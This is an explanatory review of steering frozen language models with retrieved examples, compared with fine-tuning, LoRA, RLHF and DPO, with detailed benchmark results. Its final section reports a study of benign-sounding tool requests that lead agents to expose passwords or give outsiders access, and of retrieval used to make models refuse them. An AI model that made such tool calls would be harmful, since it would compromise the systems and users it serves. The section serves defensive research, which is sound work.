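# Steering a frozen language model with retrieved text: how it compares with fine-tuning and RLHF, and when it holds

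## How retrieved text changes what a fixed model does

Steering a language model with retrieved text means changing its behaviour by choosing the text it is given, without changing the model. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on its context, all the text it processes before producing its next output. A developer who wants different behaviour can train the model further, which changes the weights, or keep the weights fixed ("freezing" the model) and add text to the context, such as example answers, a record of what a user liked or a note about an earlier mistake.

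There are often more such texts than the context can hold, and different queries need different ones. So the developer keeps them in an external store, which papers also call an index, a memory or a case bank. A search component called the retriever picks a few items for each query.

People work this way largely for practical reasons. When *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) presented its version of the method, companies offered many of the strongest models only through an interface that takes and returns text, so outsiders could not change the weights. Open models could be changed, but doing so was expensive. Fine-tuning the open model BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, took 72 graphics processors at about $15,000 each, or a little over $1 million of hardware.

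A model is frozen if nobody changes its weights during the use or experiment in question. It may have had a great deal of training beforehand, including training on human feedback.

### Same weights, different context

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

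p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p_θ(x₁) × p_θ(x₂ | x₁) × … × p_θ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, and the vertical bar means "given". θ is the same in every factor, but the text to the right of the bar differs from one occasion to the next, so a developer who controls that text has some control over the output.

How much retrieved text can steer a model depends on the model's ability to pick up a pattern from its context and continue it, which researchers call in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the standard demonstration in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They described a task in words, added worked examples, typically 10 to 100 (as many as fitted into a context of 2,048 tokens), and asked for the next answer. With the same weights in every run, GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with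 an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

Brown and colleagues also found that large models gained more from the examples than small ones did, so the same retrieved text may steer one model well and another hardly at all. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. If it is mostly recognition, context can select among behaviours the model already has but will not easily add new ones.

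### From query to context

A typical retrieval system goes through five steps.

1. Before any query arrives, an encoder (usually a much smaller neural network) converts each item in the store into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. When a query comes in, the encoder embeds that as well.
2. The retriever compares the query's embedding with those in the store. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
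3. The retriever takes the K items with the highest scores, the "top K".
4. Software inserts the text of those items into the context, normally ahead of the query.
5. The frozen model generates its answer from the combined text.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built a store of 21 million passages by cutting Wikipedia into 100-word pieces. A specialised index makes the comparison fast at that size. Retrieval can also work without neural embeddings. Ram and colleagues compared three neural retrievers with BM25, an older formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query, and BM25 helped their language models most.

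The simplest way to do step 4 is to paste all K items into one context, which works until the context is full. Shi and colleagues avoid that limit by running the model K times, each time with one item in front of the query, and averaging the K sets of next-token probabilities. Items more similar to the query get more weight in the average.

### Changing the weights instead

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest alternative. The developer collects inputs paired with the answers the model should give, then continues training to make those answers more probable. According to Brown and colleagues, this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first, which for GPT-3 means another 350 gigabytes. The developer can undo the training by restoring a saved copy of the old weights.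 Undoing the effect of a single bad example is harder because that effect is spread across the whole network, and the reliable fix is to retrain without the example.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the change much smaller. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, it holds about 151 million numbers, while a B with four columns and an A with four rows together hold about 98,000. On GPT-3, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can undo the change by subtracting BA, then switch tasks by adding the product of a different pair. LoRA still counts as fine-tuning, even though W₀ is unchanged, because the model now computes with different numbers. The single bad example is as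 hard to remove as before, since it is mixed into B and A with all the others.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is for cases where people can judge answers more easily than they can write ideal ones. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Finally, on another 31,000 prompts, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the scores. The usual objective for this last stage is

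average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the reference model is the one that came out of the first stage. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets how heavily it counts. Without the penalty the model could drift to outputs on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF changes the weights, so undoing it again means restoring the earlier copy. If the labellers preferred the wrong thing, the developer has to correct the rankings and repeat the later stages.

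Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result about what the best model under that objective looks like. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model approves a refund with probability 0.9 and refuses it with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for approving. With β at 1, the best model refuses with probability 0.23. With β at 0.25 it refuses with probability 0.86. Rafailov and colleagues turn this relation around, so that the reward of an answer can be read off from how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model did. The training data are then just pairs, one preferred and one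 dispreferred answer to the same prompt, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β log[π_θ(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π_θ(dispreferred)/π_ref(dispreferred)] )

where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on this loss raises the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the model during training. The output is still a new set of weights, with the same way back as for ordinary fine-tuning.

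These methods can be combined, since LoRA determines which numbers training can change and the others determine the direction of the change. Retrieval differs from all of them in how a developer undoes a change. Once the developer deletes the text from the store, the model no longer reads it, starting with the next query. *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey by Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes the broader trade-off. Training the model offers broad flexibility, but it costs more than changing the memory around a frozen model and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while acquiring new ones. Developers can replace parts of the memory independently, but the frozen model's own abilities limit what the whole system can do.

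### A formula for a retrieval-steered agent

An agent, in this literature, is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as writing text: it searches the web, calls software tools or approves a payment. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, put the behaviour of an agent that retrieves past cases into one line:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p_LLM(a | s, c), summed over all cases c in M

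The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s when its store is M. Each case c is a record of an earlier situation, the action taken and the reward that followed. The retrieval policy μ(c | s, M) is the probability that the retriever picks case c. The last factor, p_LLM(a | s, c), is the probability that the language model takes action a after reading the situation and that case. The right side multiplies these two probabilities for each case and adds up the products.

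With the weights frozen, p_LLM is a fixed function. For a given situation, a developer can change only μ, meaning which cases the retriever favours, and M, meaning which cases exist to be picked. (Standing instructions are text as well, and a developer could rewrite those; the formula counts them as part of s.)

Suppose an online shop uses such an agent for refund requests, and a customer asks for money back on an opened item. The store holds two cases. After reading case A, in which the shop refunded a similar item, the model approves with probability 0.9. After reading case B, in which the shop refused, it approves with probability 0.1. If the retriever picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the agent approves with probability

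0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Change the retrieval weights to 0.1 and 0.9, and the figure becomes

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

That is a large change in behaviour without any training. But the result is always a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1, so no choice of weights can move it outside that range. A shop that wants such requests approved at most 2% of the time has to add a text, perhaps a written rule or a clearer precedent, that makes the model approve with probability 0.02 or less, and the retriever has to pick that text almost every time. Whether such a text exists for a given model and goal is partly a mathematical question.

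Preference training has no such bound. In the earlier refund example, lowering β to 0.1 raises the probability of refusal from 0.1 to above 0.999. However, an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however large its reward, because preference training only rescales the reference model's probabilities.

The range from 0.1 to 0.9 holds for an agent that reads one case at a time. The averaging method of Shi and colleagues has the same form, applied token by token. But many systems paste several cases into one context, and the model's separate responses to A and B do not determine its response to both together. That response could be 0.5, or it could be 0.95 if the model takes B as the exception that explains why A applies here. The formula still works if c stands for a whole set of texts, but a store of 1,000 cases contains about 8.25 trillion different sets of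 five, which is too many to test. A developer who has checked how the model responds to each case alone therefore does not yet know how it will respond to combinations.

According to *MemRL* (2026), earlier systems usually set the retrieval weights μ using a fixed measure such as cosine similarity. This gives less control than the formula suggests. Shi and colleagues make each item's weight proportional to e raised to its similarity score. If case A scores 0.9 and case B scores 0.7, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and the shop's agent approves with probability 0.54, which is close to even although A is clearly the better match. Dividing the scores by 0.1 first, as Shi and colleagues do when they train their retriever, changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12 and raises the probability of approval to 0.80. With or without this scaling, the score measures how similar a case is, not whether reading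 it leads to a good action. *Memento-Skills* (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented dialogue among engineers, in which a customer asks about a refund and the retriever returns a case about password resets with a cosine similarity of 0.91. Memento addresses this by learning μ from the results of past retrievals.

### From supplying facts to steering

Retrieval was first used in this field to supply facts. Lewis and colleagues coined the name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in 2020. Their system retrieved Wikipedia passages for a question and averaged a generator's answers over them, using the same kind of sum as the formula above. They fine-tuned both the generator and the part of the retriever that embeds the query, so the system was not frozen. In one experiment, however, they held the trained model fixed and swapped the store of text it retrieved from. They listed 82 political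 offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked who held each one. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. With mismatched years, accuracy fell to 12% (2018 text, 2016 leaders) and 4% (2016 text, 2018 leaders). On this kind of question, the answers depended far more on the store than on the weights. But the model's training had rewarded it for using retrieved passages, so applying the result to frozen models would require further evidence.

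In 2023, Ram and colleagues placed retrieved passages in front of the input of unmodified models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, retrieval lowered the perplexity of a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights from 26.3 to 21.5, below the 22.0 of a model more than twice its size without retrieval. The strongest model in the test, a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights whose training data already included Wikipedia, improved only from 6.3 to 6.1. The same year, Shi and colleagues applied retrieval to Codex, an OpenAI model that they could reach only through its interface, and raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 68.3% to 71.4%. Training the retriever on feedback from another frozen model raised the score to 71.8%.

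In all of these tests, the retrieved text helps because it contains information relevant to the answer. Steering uses the same pipeline to move the model's behaviour toward a chosen objective. An early example is *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022). When a user asked GPT-3 what word is similar to "good", it answered "wood", which sounds similar. The user replied that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the system stored that correction with the question. When the user later asked for a word similar to "surprised", the system retrieved the correction and added it to the prompt, and GPT-3 answered "amazed". GPT-3 could presumably already produce the synonym, and the correction specified which task the user meant.

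*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, draws a related distinction between factual memory, which records knowledge about users and the environment, and experiential memory, which improves an agent's problem-solving through the tasks it has carried out. It also contrasts RAG's access to a static body of knowledge with an agent memory that persists and changes as the agent works. But facts and steering can overlap. A stored rule that refunds above a certain sum need a manager's approval is both a fact about the shop and an instruction to the agent. A more useful test is how one would score the result. If the text supplies facts, one would check whether the answer is correct, but if it steers, one would measure the chosen objective, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests or how closely its writing matches one user's taste.

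Retrieval is also harder for steering than for answering factual questions. A passage on the same subject as a factual question has a fair chance of containing the answer, but two refund requests in nearly the same words may call for opposite decisions. Madaan and colleagues assume that a fixed model makes similar mistakes on similar questions, so a correction for one will suit the other. They also gave their system a gate for ignoring irrelevant corrections, and the prompt included examples of how to apply relevant ones. GPT-3's accuracy rose on all four of their tasks, two about words and two about ethical judgments, as corrections accumulated. However, the users were simulated and their feedback came from the datasets' labels, so it was cleaner than what real customers would write.

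## Example answers in the prompt against instruction tuning and RLHF

A base model is a language model that has had only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Questions on web pages often appear in lists, and the model continues that pattern. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers, and many then add RLHF. In 2023, some researchers tried to skip both steps by putting example answers in the context of a frozen base model. They called this in-context alignment, where "alignment" means answering users helpfully, clearly and safely.

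The reason to expect example answers in the prompt to work was the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper, proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. Its evidence was that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produced a good assistant. If 1,000 examples are enough for training, perhaps a handful are enough in the prompt.

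### Retrieved examples for an untuned model

Han (2023) tried this with retrieval in *In-Context Alignment*. The store held 9,716 prompts from a public dataset, each with an answer by ChatGPT. For each test prompt, a general-purpose retriever picked the most similar stored prompts, about nine on average. Han put these and their answers in front of the test prompt, with the closest match last. The frozen model was the base version of Llama-2 with 13 billion weights. GPT-4 compared the frozen model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

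Without examples, the base model won 11.4% of the comparisons. It won 62.9% with random examples from the store and 78.4% with retrieved ones, so most of the gain came from having any examples, and choosing similar ones added 15.5 points. Llama-2-chat, which Meta made from the same base model with instruction tuning and RLHF, won 84.1%. The gap was wider against ChatGPT, a stronger opponent. The base model with retrieved examples won or drew 38% of the time, and Llama-2-chat won or drew 58%.

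When a user asked for a brutal insult full of swearing, the base model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Han looked at the examples the retriever had picked. ChatGPT had refused the two closest prompts (one asked for a dirty joke, the other for help cursing someone) and answered the next three, which were harmless. Han guesses that the model could continue either pattern.

### Comparing a base model and a tuned model token by token

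Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence of what tuning changes. They had the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The rest were mostly words of politeness, structure or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results.

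Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a model the language style of an assistant. Their evidence is a little weaker than that, because at every position after the first, the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written, and that text was already steering it. A small share of tokens can also matter a lot. In an answer of 300 tokens, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and a single "cannot" near the beginning may turn the answer into a refusal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives an example from arithmetic-style questions in which a stylistic choice affects correctness. A base model that opens with "To find" goes on to work in steps and is more often correct.

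### URIAL: three fixed examples

If tuning mostly changes how answers begin and how they are laid out, a prompt might do the same job. Lin and colleagues wrote one and called the method URIAL. It has two parts:

- a system text, which is a short standing instruction to be helpful, honest and safe and to give well-structured answers;
- three questions with model answers. One is about renewable energy, one asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and one asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money.

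The answers open with a friendly line, use numbered points where they fit, and end with a summary or an offer of more help. The answer about torture is a refusal that suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. Lin and colleagues modelled this style on ChatGPT and GPT-4. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so software can process it once and reuse the result. That isn't possible when the retriever picks new examples for every query.

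To test URIAL, they assembled just-eval-instruct, a set of 800 ordinary prompts and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 rated the ordinary answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to harmful prompts for safety. Mistral-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its official tuned version averaged 4.44. That became the headline result, though the tuned version had only had instruction tuning. When people compared 100 pairs of answers from the two Mistral models, they judged 71% to be ties and preferred URIAL in 20% and the tuned model in 9%. The comparisons with RLHF used Llama-2-chat and gave mixed results. With URIAL, the 70-billion-weight base model scored 4.74 against 4.67 for its RLHF version, but the 7-billion-weight base model scored 4.33 against 4.47.

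The paper also includes a retrieval baseline like Han's, with a much larger store of 800,000 question-answer pairs. On the smaller Llama-2 base model it averaged 3.72, better than a few plain fixed examples (3.18) but well below URIAL's 4.33. Lin and colleagues infer that well-written examples in the right style work better than relevant ones. However, URIAL differed from the baseline in three ways: its examples were fixed, its answers had a special style, and it had a system text. Lin and colleagues did not run retrieval over restyled answers, so their experiment does not show which difference mattered. More than half of the gap between retrieval and URIAL comes from the safety rating, where retrieval scored 2.17 and URIAL 4.29. Across the other five ratings, retrieval averaged 4.03 and URIAL 4.34. A fixed prompt that includes a refusal shows it to the model every time, while a retriever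 may not find one.

### The same prompt on MT-Bench

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on newer models and on an established benchmark, MT-Bench. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, including maths, coding, reasoning and writing. Each question has a follow-up that depends on the first answer, and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. Only 8% of the prompts in just-eval-instruct come from MT-Bench.

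| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
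| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beats the tuned version only on the first answers of Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, the two models on which Lin and colleagues had reported wins for it. On follow-up questions, the tuned version scores higher for every model, with a four-point lead for GPT-4.

The skills on which URIAL trails tuning vary by model. For Llama-3-70B the gap is largest in maths (3.80 with URIAL, 7.35 tuned), extraction and coding, which fits Lin and colleagues' caveat that such tasks may still need tuning. For GPT-4 the gap is under one point in maths but four points in the humanities.

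Zhao and colleagues also tested the method's parts separately. Some of its success came from Lin and colleagues' settings for picking tokens, which always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any prompt and 7.00 with URIAL. Removing the rules in the system text made no clear difference on this benchmark. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) likewise reports that examples matter more than the system text or the format.

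They then changed the examples. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with URIAL's three. With the questions deleted and only the answers left, it still scored 6.83. With answers taken from a different category of question, its score fell to 3.73. The model seems to rely mainly on what the answers look like, so examples in the wrong style are worse than none. This partly supports Lin and colleagues, but it also suggests that filling a store with whatever question-answer pairs are at hand could make the model's responses worse.

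### More examples, and the same examples as training data

One obvious remedy is to use more examples. By 2024, context windows could hold about 50 examples on Mistral-7B v0.2 and more than 200 on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues drew their examples at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality question-answer pairs. Scores on first answers rose until the prompt held between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off below those of the tuned models. Scores on answers to follow-up questions fell as examples were added, eventually below those of the base model with no examples.

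The follow-up problem arises partly because each of URIAL's examples contained only one question and answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding many of them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.81, but they had also used MT-Bench scores to pick the examples. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, the six examples gave 8.2%, hardly better than URIAL's 7.3%, while three random SkillMix examples gave 11.6%.

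The official tuned models were trained on far more data than any prompt contained, so the table does not compare the two methods on equal terms. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which the context and the fine-tuning used the same number of examples from the same source. On Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods did about equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving beyond that. On Llama-3.1-8B, 3 to 30 examples worked better in the context than in training, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up. This supports using the prompt when a developer has a few dozen good examples and users ask one question at a time.

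On follow-up questions, however, fine-tuning on single-turn examples improved the answers, even though the training data contained no follow-ups, while putting the same kind of examples in the context made the answers worse. A comparison of next-token probabilities on 25 answers may help explain this. With URIAL in the context, Mistral's probabilities differed from the unprompted base model's for the first few tokens of an answer and then became almost identical. After fine-tuning, even on three examples, they differed throughout the answer.

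### Better-written examples

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, asked which features of an example do the work. They scored an example by its "value impact":

value impact = average over test queries of (judge's rating with the example − judge's rating without it)

They computed this separately for each of the six qualities in just-eval-instruct, then had GPT-4o rewrite good examples in various styles. For ordinary questions, a long, friendly answer with an introduction, numbered steps and a summary raised the average impact from 0.18 to 1.02. For harmful questions, an answer that refuses and then offers legitimate advice helped safety. These features are close to the ones Lin and colleagues had written in by hand.

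On the small Llama-2 base model, replacing one of three ordinary examples with a refusal raised the safety rating from 2.81 to 4.45 but slightly lowered the ratings for helpfulness and depth. Overall, the set with the refusal averaged 4.60 on Mistral-7B against URIAL's 4.50, while the two were nearly equal on Llama-2 and a third model, OLMo-7B. Plain retrieval from RIDE's own pool of candidates again scored much lower on Llama-2, at 3.38 against 4.15 for URIAL.

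Hua and colleagues also report that Mistral-7B with RIDE beats its official tuned version on all three of their benchmarks. The margin is clear on just-eval-instruct, 4.60 to 4.03, but on MT-Bench only one of the three RIDE prompts beat the tuned model. That prompt scored 6.74 against the tuned model's 6.59, while the other two scored 6.52 and 6.43. It had no refusal example and was also the least safe of the three. The tuned model was the first version, v0.1. Its successor scored 7.64 on MT-Bench in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

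### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the benchmarks. Engagement, clarity and depth make up half of the just-eval-instruct average, and a prompt full of friendly, well-organised answers is good at producing those qualities. The test also barely separates good systems from very good ones. Llama-2-chat with 7 billion weights scored 4.47 on it and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4.79, a difference of 8% of the scale. On MT-Bench the same two models are 27% of the scale apart. A narrow win on just-eval-instruct is thus weak evidence of how a model handles harder questions. The test also has few follow-up questions, so it can miss the weakness on those.

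The results also depend on the judge. Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, scored URIAL again on just-eval-instruct with GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and stricter judge. URIAL lost both comparisons it had previously won, scoring 3.56 against 3.66 for Mistral-7B and 3.97 against 4.07 for Llama-2-70B. These averages leave out safety, but that does not explain the reversal, because URIAL had also led on the other five ratings in the original test. Since these leads of 0.1 or 0.2 change sign with the judge, they are best read as ties.

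The MT-Bench results do not support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that better base models need less tuning. Averaged over both answers, the tuned Llama-2-70B scored 0.09 points higher than its base model with URIAL, while for Llama-3-70B the gap was 2.34 points. Part of the reason is that tuning improved between the two generations. But the newer base model also did worse with URIAL than the older one, scoring 6.40 against 7.11. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the best examples vary from one base model to another, and that URIAL's examples suited the models available when Lin and colleagues wrote them.

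Singla and colleagues' method adapts the prompt to the model, so their results test that suspicion. A language model repeatedly criticises and rewrites a set of example answers, then does the same with the system text for each base model. At run time a retriever picks the two examples most similar to the query, so the results also test retrieval over well-styled answers, which Lin and colleagues had not tried. With these prompts, the base versions of Mistral-7B (4.06) and Llama-2-70B (4.23) beat their tuned versions, which had only a basic prompt. The base version of Llama-3-8B scored 3.88, below its tuned version's 4.07.

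The fairer comparison also gives the tuned models optimised prompts. The tuned version of Mistral then scored 4.06, the same as its base model. Tuned Llama-2-70B scored 4.36, which was 0.13 above its base model, and tuned Llama-3-8B scored 4.40, which was 0.52 above its base model. Tuning therefore made no measurable difference to Mistral, a 2023 model, but it improved Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, considerably, even though the benchmark suits prompting.

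### What is left of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Part of the dispute is over what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure it by how much information a developer must add to a model's weights to reach a given score. They write the addition as a computer program and count its length in bits, whether it contains a compressed prompt, compressed training data or LoRA matrices:

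C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that, given the weights θ, scores at least δ on task T

The true minimum program length can't be computed, so the study reports upper bounds from a search for short programs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the unmodified base models answered between 2.6% and 29.6% correctly. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. At the shortest lengths, the best programs were mostly prompts with examples, including URIAL. Programs that trained the model on data scored higher but were longer.

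This supports a limited form of the hypothesis, that a little text can draw out a lot of ability the model gained in pretraining. It doesn't show that text can provide everything tuning does. With SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, no program tried on the pretrained version scored above 58.4% on GSM8K, while the version with the developers' own post-training (all the tuning after pretraining) reached 82.8%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the figures were 49.6% and 70.5%. Post-training included practice data for both tests, so some of the difference may come from preparation for them.

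The claim about RLHF has to be even narrower. A few good examples can make some base models answer single questions about as well as an early RLHF model such as Llama-2-chat, at least when a language model judges the answers. But ChatGPT wrote Han's examples, and URIAL's imitate the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, both of which had been trained with RLHF. In that sense, the prompts benefit from preference training already done on other models. Such examples would be harder to write for an objective that no existing model had been tuned for.

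Most developers start from a tuned model, and adding examples to its prompt has mixed effects. Adding URIAL to the tuned Mistral-7B v0.2 lowered its MT-Bench average from 7.55 to 7.21, but the optimised prompts of Singla and colleagues raised the tuned Llama-3-8B from 4.07 to 4.40 on just-eval-instruct. Tuning can also make retrieved examples more useful. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models 32 retrieved examples before each text they classified, and the tuned version of each model did better than its base version. Other researchers have given tuned models retrieved pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers, the same material that DPO would use for training.

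## Refusing harmful tool requests with retrieved preference pairs

*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) tests whether DPO or retrieval is better at making tool-using models refuse harmful requests when both use the same preference pairs. The models use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models call outside software, for example to read and edit files.

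The harmful requests in this experiment sound innocuous. A polite request involving some files can lead to a tool call that exposes passwords or gives an outsider access to the computer. Earlier tests that Halloran cites suggest that models rely heavily on alarming words to spot danger. Llama-3 models refused requests containing such words but carried out the same requests without them.

### Two stores and one instruction

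The retrieval method, RAG-Pref, has four steps.

1. The developer puts preferred items in one store and dispreferred items in another.
2. For each query, the retriever takes the top K items from each store.
3. Software adds both sets to the system prompt, with an instruction to follow the preferred examples and avoid the dispreferred ones.
4. The frozen model answers.

If the dispreferred store is empty, RAG-Pref is ordinary retrieval. DPO always compares two answers to the same prompt, but RAG-Pref can show a preferred item from one prompt next to a dispreferred item from another.

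Halloran used GPT-4o to turn entries in a public catalogue of security flaws into 1,150 harmful requests that a model could carry out with ten file-handling tools. He used 1,035 for training and 115 for testing, and added 1,035 benign training requests written with Claude. In a harmful pair, the preferred response is a refusal and the dispreferred one is the harmful series of tool calls. In a benign pair, the preferred response uses the right tool and the dispreferred one uses a tool that does the opposite, such as writing to a file instead of reading it.

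The contents of the two stores are less clear. In the 2026 description, both stores were built from these pairs, which would put refusals among the preferred items. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025), an earlier preprint on the same data, describes a preferred store of only benign examples and a dispreferred store of only harmful ones. The average refusal rates quoted in the preprint for two of the models match the later ones after rounding, so both papers may describe the same runs. If so, the retrieved text contained no refusals and only showed the model harmful requests like the user's, marked as things to avoid.

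### Refusal rates

The experiment covered five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model responded to each of the 115 harmful test requests ten times, and the table gives the percentage of responses that were refusals. SafeDPO is a variant of DPO for data with safety labels.

| Model | No added method | DPO | SafeDPO | RAG-Pref | DPO + RAG-Pref | SafeDPO + RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
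| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 45 | 47 | 63 | 74 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 43 | 45 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 31 | 40 | 28 | 58 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 15 | 13 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 18 | 19 | 64 | 68 | 64 |

Neither DPO nor SafeDPO raised any model's refusal rate above 47%. Averaged over the five models, the rate was 22% at the start, 30% after DPO, 33% after SafeDPO and 62% with retrieval alone. Llama-3.1-8B had the widest gap, with 43% after DPO and 95% with retrieval.

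Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, is the exception. Retrieval alone raised its refusal rate only to 28%, less than either kind of training did, but SafeDPO and retrieval together raised it to 88%. In one example, the model complied after DPO alone. With retrieval alone it mentioned security but still offered to help, and it refused only with both. Halloran describes retrieval as a reminder, during use, of what the model learned in training. That fits this model but can't fully explain the effect, because retrieval also worked on models without the extra training. Combining the two mattered mainly for the two smallest models. For the other three, adding training to retrieval raised the rate by at most four points.

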